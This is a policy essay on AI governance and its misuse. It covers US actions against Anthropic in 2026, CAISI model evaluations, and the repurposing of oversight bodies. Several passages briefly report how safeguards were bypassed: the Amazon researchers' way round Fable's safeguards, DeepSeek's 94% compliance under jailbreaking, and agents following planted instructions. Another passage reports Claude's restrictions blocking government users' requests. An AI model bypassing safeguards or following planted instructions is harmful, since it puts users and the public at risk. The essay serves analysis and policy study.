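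Ball proposes a severe penalty for lenient certifiers. If a certifier ignores a problem, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it has certified then loses its protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would therefore avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But the threat works only if the commission can recognise bad auditing. Without expert staff, it would have to wait for a major harm to show which certifier was careless. Hadfield and Clark's system has the same weakness, because companies that can switch regulators can choose a lenient one unless somebody competent sets a minimum standard.

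A public supervisor would also have to cover what the market leaves out. Ball's legal protection applies to misuse by customers, not to a company's own use of its models, so it gives an executive no reason to let auditors look for secret loyalties in an internal system. It also does little to make a company share evidence. The White House accord calls for its signatories to accept independent outside auditors, but METR's experience suggests that an auditor's independence benefits the public less if the company decides what the auditor may publish. A supervisor with a right to see the unredacted evidence could fix this, but it would then hold the secrets that Anthropic wanted to keep from its competitors.

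Governments without enough experts might use outside ones. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres to assess the government's standards for evaluating frontier models. This would bring in people able to catch officials' mistakes, but it would also let a department with its own interest in AI choose who assesses the standards.

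A competent supervisor would have several powers it could abuse. Under Ball's proposal, some commissioners would serve because of their government jobs, such as the director of NIST, while Congress and the president would appoint others. A president who controlled a majority could give licences to friendly certifiers. Ball tries to prevent this by limiting the commission to judging applicants' technical ability and denying it broad power to make rules, but a hostile commissioner can usually find fault with an applicant's ability. The commission could also investigate certified developers, which would give it a way to get their files.

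The commission could put pressure on a developer just by threatening to revoke its certifier's licence. Suppose a president dislikes a developer that shares its certifier with five others. The commission could let the certifier know that its licence was in doubt, and the certifier might drop the developer to protect the other five. No official would have acted against the developer, so it would have little to challenge in court. If the certifier refused, the commission would have to punish all six companies, and the other five would object loudly. That protection disappears if each certifier specialises in one kind of company, as Ball hopes some will, because a certifier with a single large client is easy to target.

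Ball told 80,000 Hours that AI supervisors could borrow a practice from bank regulation, in which an examiner warns a bank about something that breaks no rule but could get out of hand, then checks again months later. He noted that American bank supervision is very secretive by design. Developers might be more open with a supervisor who kept their problems confidential, but outsiders would struggle to notice if the president's critics received more of these warnings than his friends.

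## How US authorities were used against one AI developer in 2026

Arguments about the misuse of governance capacity mostly concern hypothetical officials, but two disputes in 2026 involved real ones. In March the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a risk to its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and for 18 days the public could not use them at all. How much either case should count against giving government more power over AI depends on whether officials were punishing a critic or protecting the country.

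### Laws against sabotage

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010, when it feared that a globalised computer industry would let enemies plant malicious code or faulty parts in military systems. The law, now section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. In instructions issued in 2012, the Pentagon described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

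The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power but defines a risk more broadly. The D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the act, explained how the power works in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency head must decide in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also warn the supplier and hear its reply, but its head can exclude the supplier before this step by declaring an urgent national security interest.

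### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

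In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

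The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had already questioned a contractor's use of Claude in one operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the exchange to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the exchange a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

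Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thinks a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But his *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) says a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on. Anyone who distrusts private power has reason to take this seriously, because the executives who set those limits are not accountable to voters. The obvious remedy, though, was for the Pentagon to buy its AI from another vendor. Hegseth said many were available, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

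On 24 February, Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential.

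Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

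Other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, cut off Claude or began removing it within days, without waiting for the paperwork. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about doing business with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

In court, the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Justice Department lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. By then, other law firms had warned clients that they might be safer reconsidering their relationship with Anthropic. An order that an official has no power to give can still do a lot of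 damage if the people who receive it are unsure whether he has that power.

### Two courts reach different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The table compares the two designations.

| | Designation the court set aside | Designation the court upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
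| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Those first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most of the case in August. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. The Pentagon had not mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond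 before they acted.

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. By then the government had largely abandoned Michael's claim about a backdoor. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the military, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

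In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial loss for one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. In September, the majority ruled that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. According to the opinion, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the act's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin's record describes one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the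 ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority thought the Pentagon could cut off Claude entirely instead of investigating every contractor's use of it. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so much of the difference between the results comes from Congress's choice of words. A legislature that writes "any person" instead of "an adversary" may not expect the change to matter, and it may matter only when an official wants to use the law against an American company.

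The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding, since he tied his threat to the clause two days before Amodei publicly refused it. Lin answered that the government had said in its own filings that it feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said, so accepting the clause would not have protected the company. This inference is weak because Hegseth had demanded that the company accept the clause.

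But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why the Treasury had to stop or why a military caterer, say, could no longer buy anything from Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation fits these broader measures better. Even if the measures weren't retaliation for speech, Hegseth had still threatened to label a company a security risk to win a contract negotiation. Judge Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that the next supplier would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

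Critics of the appeals ruling share her concern. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief for Anthropic, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

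On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the rehearing because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The exclusion stood in the meantime. The government was expected to appeal in the California case, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

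### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Fable went on general sale, while Mythos went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it.

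A 24-hour scramble followed, Rasser writes. It ended on Friday 12 June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, which Anthropic said gave no specific details of the security concern.

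Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

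To avoid shutting down under the next such order, a company will need to know its users' nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. An export rule could therefore lead companies to build a surveillance tool that no legislature had asked for. The checks would create records linking real identities to AI use, and a later official could demand those records for another purpose.

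Anthropic disputed the danger. In its own tests, the company found that older and weaker models, including some from rival companies, could produce the same results Amazon reported. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, so it is not a neutral judge. It says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the researchers' views.

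On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The company also promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and to assign technical staff to work with them. It agreed to tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.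 Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The word could refer to a better filter, but it is vague enough to cover demands unrelated to security.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports". Under those rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be treated as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in Ohio, for example, may need a licence to give a foreign colleague the design of a restricted machine.

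Fable runs on Anthropic's servers, so users send questions and get answers but don't receive the model's design. A Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites points out that when a foreigner prompts a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country.

The government's best reply is that a hostile user can do harm with a model's abilities without holding a copy of it. That is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it does not show that Congress has done so. Some answers might also contain technical information that export law already controls, but this would justify controls on those answers more easily than a ban on all use, including help with an essay.

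If access to a model counts as an export, the Commerce Department can effectively take an American-hosted model off the market by writing to one company, as long as that company can't separate foreign users from Americans. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had no such authority. The controls ended a week later, and in late July Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

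### Did a voluntary order create licensing?

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The order also created a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed this approach.

In his June commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, Dean Ball argues that it created licensing anyway, as he says he predicted when Trump signed it. He points to the order against Fable and to OpenAI, which appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

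DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Neither this request nor the Fable recall proves that Trump's June executive order was the cause. Lutnick used a 2018 export law and could have sent the same letter without the order. Fable was also already on sale, so the government recalled it instead of withholding approval. The GPT-5.6 request is closer to licensing, but it was not legally binding, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious.

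Even so, Ball is largely right about how the system worked in June. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to agree to what officials request. After one well-publicised order, officials may get the same result from other developers with a telephone call, which leaves nothing for a court to review. The terms of Fable's return also fit his account. Early access for government testers was supposed to be voluntary, yet Anthropic expanded it while the government was blocking two of its products. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals. That is possible, but it was negotiating from a weak position.

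His claim would be weaker if a developer released a comparable model without consulting the government and suffered no penalty. Two cases in one month are also too few to show that a permanent system exists. The evidence for his complaint about the missing criteria is stronger, because the administration was still withholding its finished testing framework in September.

According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large developer can satisfy such a process more easily than a small one, so Anthropic's support for this licensing-like power is not evidence that the power would be harmless.

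### Retaliation or a badly handled security concern

The evidence of punishment is much stronger in the Pentagon case. Trump and Hegseth announced the measures on social media, with insults, before anyone had completed the formal risk assessment, and Hegseth called his decision final. The government also kept negotiating with a supplier it described as a threat, and in April White House officials held friendly talks with Amodei about Mythos. Officials who believed that Anthropic would sabotage its software would probably not have done either. But the two sides also disagreed about who should control military AI, and the Pentagon was entitled to end the contract over that. Officials seem to have started with a legitimate interest and then taken far harsher measures than it required.

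It is reasonable to suspect that the June order was retaliation, but this has not been established. Rasser says an objective observer could conclude that personal animosity played a part, given the earlier feud, though his argument doesn't depend on it. Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar. That history makes Lutnick's unexplained letter look worse.

Several facts suggest that the government's actions were not purely vindictive. The warning came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. The government relaxed the controls in stages as Anthropic fixed the problem, and a purely vindictive official would have had little reason to stop after 18 days. Officials also restrained OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic.

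The request to OpenAI is evidence about whether officials acted from spite or from genuine alarm about powerful models, and its strength depends on how likely it was under each explanation. A reader might think there was a 20% chance that officials would also have restricted OpenAI if they were acting from spite, and a 60% chance if they were alarmed. If that reader initially thought the two explanations equally likely, the probability of spite falls from 50% to 25%. For a reader who took the feud more seriously and started at 70%, it falls to about 44%. These calculations treat the explanations as mutually exclusive, but dislike could also have made officials quicker to believe a real warning. Officials sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, and nobody outside government knows whether they did so because Fable was already on sale or because Anthropic made it.

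The evidence therefore best supports the account that officials had a real security concern in June and handled it badly. That is still worrying, because well-meaning officials cut off people around the world from two products based on a report that, as far as the public knows, nobody independent had checked.

### Old powers and new capacity

Across the two cases, officials used supply-chain laws from 2010 and 2018 and an export law from 2018. They would have had all three laws even if nobody had ever proposed an AI agency, and neither case began with a testing body, a compute registry or a legal reporting channel. The cases are direct evidence about broad coercive powers, especially those that let an official act before explaining why.

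These cases also show that the usual checks do little when the government acts quickly. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early March and sent its supporting material on 19 March. The D.C. Circuit held that any error in skipping the earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since had its chance to object and had failed. On that reasoning, a secretary loses nothing by declaring an urgency that doesn't exist, as long as he hears the company afterwards and isn't persuaded. The court's decision came nearly seven months after the exclusion. In the export case, Commerce withdrew its order 18 days after issuing it, well before a court could be expected to rule on its legality.

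Limited technical knowledge made both actions less precise. In his memo, Michael warned of hidden access to a deployed model, a risk that anyone familiar with how the military ran Claude could have ruled out. Commerce used a rule about nationality because one was available under export law, although a weakness in a filter has nothing to do with the user's nationality. An agency of the kind Rasser proposes might have asked for a fix and left the product on sale.

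Expertise would have helped only if decision-makers had used it. The Pentagon already tested every version of Claude it used. Hegseth told several congressional committees that no less intrusive measure was available, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record showing that he had considered one.

Where testing affected events, it favoured restraint. The Pentagon's tests were one reason Lin doubted the danger, and CAISI's work seems to have helped Anthropic get its models back. These cases are therefore a good argument against vague emergency powers, but not against testing bodies. Testing becomes more dangerous, though, when whoever controls it also holds such a power. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. A competent testing body will therefore find some flaw in almost every model, and an official who wants to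 block one will usually have a technical excuse.

An agreed measure of a flaw's severity would make such excuses harder to use. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a flaw by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to exploit and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the June report would have scored low on the first criterion. If officials had already published a threshold, they would have had to explain why they were acting below it. For now, the companies writing the scale are the ones a threshold would constrain, so they have an interest in a high threshold.

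## How often monitoring and testing institutions change purpose

Two disputes in one year, both involving the same company, are not enough to estimate how often officials repurpose an oversight institution. An estimate would require a longer list of institutions, including unremarkable ones, and a rule for deciding which changes count.

*The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, the system must come to do something different in kind, and the change must happen so quietly that people miss the chance to object. An announced decision to use tax files for deportations would be repurposing but not function creep, because people would notice it.

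Repurposing is sometimes welcome. Few people mind that the seismic and underwater listening stations that governments built to detect nuclear tests now also supply data to tsunami warning centres.

### Repurposing, abolition and a change of policy

A new government can close an institution. Closing it wastes the public money spent on it and leaves a gap, but nobody can abuse a testing body that no longer exists. An institution can also become less active while keeping its name, as when the US government's AI testing centre stopped publishing its assessments. In either case, its files remain usable.

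A new government can also give an institution new aims. Voters are entitled to a change of policy, and the change is legitimate if ministers announce it, have legal authority for it and let the people affected challenge it. But applying a new policy to future work is easier to defend than finding a new use for existing records, because a company that handed over test results under one administration's promise of secrecy never agreed to the next administration's plans for them.

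The remaining cases are uses outside the institution's legal purpose, or uses that officials hide. These matter most for the case against governance capacity. It is often unclear which uses belong in this group, and much of the disagreement about how common repurposing is comes from where people draw the line.

### Two safety institutes change their names

On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its safety tests and voluntary agreements with developers, but gained several tasks related to international rivalry: assessing how widely other countries' AI was spreading, looking for backdoors in adversaries' models,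 and helping ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the renamed institute was continuing its core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both may be right, since the testers could keep running the same tests while their superiors wanted the results for a different purpose. Lutnick announced the change openly and developers could still withdraw from the agreements, so it was a legitimate change of policy. But it was also a step towards racing, so even a legitimate change can bring about one of the outcomes that critics of governance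 capacity fear.

Control of the centre has shifted less openly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, in about April, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Around the same time, according to ABC News, the centre's director was hired and fired within days.

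Graham (2026), in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reports a similar move at the Environmental Protection Agency, where a new unit inside the administrator's office replaced the formerly independent research office in 2025. Neither move is repurposing in itself, and a government may have good managerial reasons for both. But scientists who work in a political appointee's office are easier to redirect, and outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

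Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science organisation. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

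The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the defence partnership as a sign of the government's turn towards military and national security uses of AI. The UK institute moved closer to the police and the armed forces, which counts against it for readers worried about surveillance or racing. But Kyle's claim has held up fairly well. A ministerial statement ten days later, carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), still listed dangers from AI models themselves alongside misuse by criminals, and the institute was publishing evaluations of unsanctioned behaviour by models in September 2026. Because the institute dropped bias and free speech, ministers also had one less reason to ask it about a model's opinions.

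### Measuring what a model says about politics

CAISI took up that subject in September 2025, when it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside four American ones. Most of the evaluation was ordinary technical work. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted by testers.

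The evaluation also counted how often models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. CAISI used a dataset of "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The V3.1 model repeated the narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

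CAISI repeated the exercise in November 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from China's Moonshot AI. This time it published a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports that the model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had added questions and talking points since September.

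This work has a reasonable case behind it, since a bank or school that builds on a foreign model may want to know whether the model repeats a foreign government's propaganda, and CAISI's mandate includes "malign foreign influence". The Commerce Department had assigned the task openly, so it was not repurposing.

CAISI's method for scoring models on Chinese Communist Party talking points would work just as well on American politics, since substituting an opposition party's talking points would take an afternoon. A July 2025 executive order had already told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. If asked to check this, CAISI could adapt its existing method, while a testing body that had never scored political answers would have to start from nothing.

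It has apparently not happened. CAISI's next major evaluation of a Chinese model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), also suggests some restraint. It covers capability and cost, with no political score, and reports a result unfavourable to American companies, that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the most cost-competitive comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. In the earlier evaluation Lutnick had boasted that "American AI dominates". A testing body that existed only to support that claim would probably have left out the cost comparison. The evidence is limited, however, because the centre stopped publishing a few months later.

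### A reporting duty that lasted less than a year

President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. The Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to tell the department every quarter about any large training run or computing cluster they had or planned within six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The questions would have covered who held the model weights, how the company guarded them, and what its own tests had shown about biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication.

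Some critics thought this was already repurposing. A Mercatus Center paper argues that the order stretched the act beyond its text and history. It says the act has traditionally been used to boost production, stockpile goods or put some purchase orders ahead of others, and that collecting safety information does none of these. The proposed rule can be partly defended, because the act expressly allows the president to gather information for studies of whether industry can support national defence. But the rule also stated openly that the reports would help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of the most capable models, as well as whether they were safe. The same reports would therefore have served both a safety regulator and an official who wanted to race to build more capable models.

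President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just under a year after the survey. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that the duty to submit test results and the pending rule stopped that day, while much of the order's other work was already finished and would probably stay in place. The duty and the rule were abolished rather than repurposed, so an abusive controller gained only whatever use the old survey answers might have.

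The episode weakens the case for building early. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to undo than people expect, which is one of their reasons for not regulating too soon, but the reporting duty was easy to undo. Capacity that rests on an executive order may last only until the next inauguration, so a country could spend money preparing for a dangerous future and no longer have that capacity when it is needed.

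### Export licences with a price

US controls on chip exports stayed in place after the change of government, and the new administration also used them to seek revenue. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from strengthening China's armed forces. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

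A payment to the Treasury does not make selling a chip to China safer if the sale endangers Americans, and if the sale is harmless, a national security law gives no reason to block it or charge for allowing it. The administration argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which may be a good reason to grant a licence but does not justify taking a percentage. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the government turned to a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, which may be easier to defend legally.

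This is the clearest case of an AI-related policy tool being repurposed in the United States. Officials had created the power to block valuable sales, and found that they could charge companies for permission to make them. They did so publicly, and the controls still serve their original purpose by restricting many sales. But a company's access to a large market now depended partly on negotiating with the president, and other companies could see that.

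### China's single procedure

China has used one procedure from the start to check AI models for both danger and political content. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which The Washington Times (2025) describes as a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess its model and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the service to the public.

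*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a Chinese technical document from February 2024, specifies what companies should assess. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated it. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes terrorism and the promotion of violence as well as subverting state power and damaging the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

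| Part of the assessment | Minimum size of the company's question bank | Minimum sample for the test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that avoids politics. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss these subjects correctly. The company also checks its training data. Inspectors read at least 4,000 samples by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard with a similar design took effect in November 2025.

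Political testing in China extends beyond the regulator. *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (China Media Project, 2025) describes two widely used benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, that partly measure whether a model can discuss Chinese politics correctly. Both seem to come from university researchers. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team routinely report scores in the 80s or 90s on them.

The party wanted political control from the beginning, so China should not count as a case of a safety institution being repurposed. It does show that combining safety and political testing presents little technical difficulty. The same staff can use the same method and the same 90% pass mark for both. In the United States the obstacles are legal and political, chiefly the First Amendment and CAISI's lack of power to stop a release.

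### Records that identify people

Most of the worst cases outside AI involve lists of people. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) collects cases in which governments used population registers and censuses to find members of a persecuted group. The Netherlands had an unusually thorough register that recorded religion. During the German occupation, about 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. These figures don't isolate the register's effect, because the three countries also differed in how the Germans ruled them and how easily people could hide or escape. But officials did use the register to find Jews, although its creators had intended it for ordinary administration.

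The American case is smaller, and historians can trace it more exactly. In 1942 the Census Bureau supplied counts of Japanese Americans, in some places for individual city blocks, which helped the army plan their removal from the West Coast. The bureau long maintained that it had released no names, but in 2007 Seltzer and Anderson published archival evidence that in 1943 it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A wartime law had suspended the bureau's duty of confidentiality, so the disclosure was probably legal.

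Tax records are a current example. For decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns and told them the law kept their information confidential. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that immigration officers could request taxpayers' addresses under an exception for criminal investigations. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. In November a federal judge found that the IRS had broken the law by supplying them, partly because the requests lacked details that the exception requires. In February 2026, in a separate case, an appeals court declined to block the agreement itself.

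Supporters can fairly call the agreement a change of policy, since voters had elected a president who promised mass deportations and his officials cited a statute. The objection is that people who had already filed gave their addresses under one understanding and could not take them back. Their case is closer than the Dutch one to what an AI developer or a whistleblower would face, because an ordinary elected government collected the information and later changed hands.

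These cases are more relevant to confidential reporting channels that keep employees' names and to cloud companies' customer records than to a registry of data centres.

### Inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission is a closer match for a body that inspects AI facilities. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq hid evidence, and the commission began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how. The security units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so an air force could use intercepts that might lead inspectors to a missile to locate his guards.

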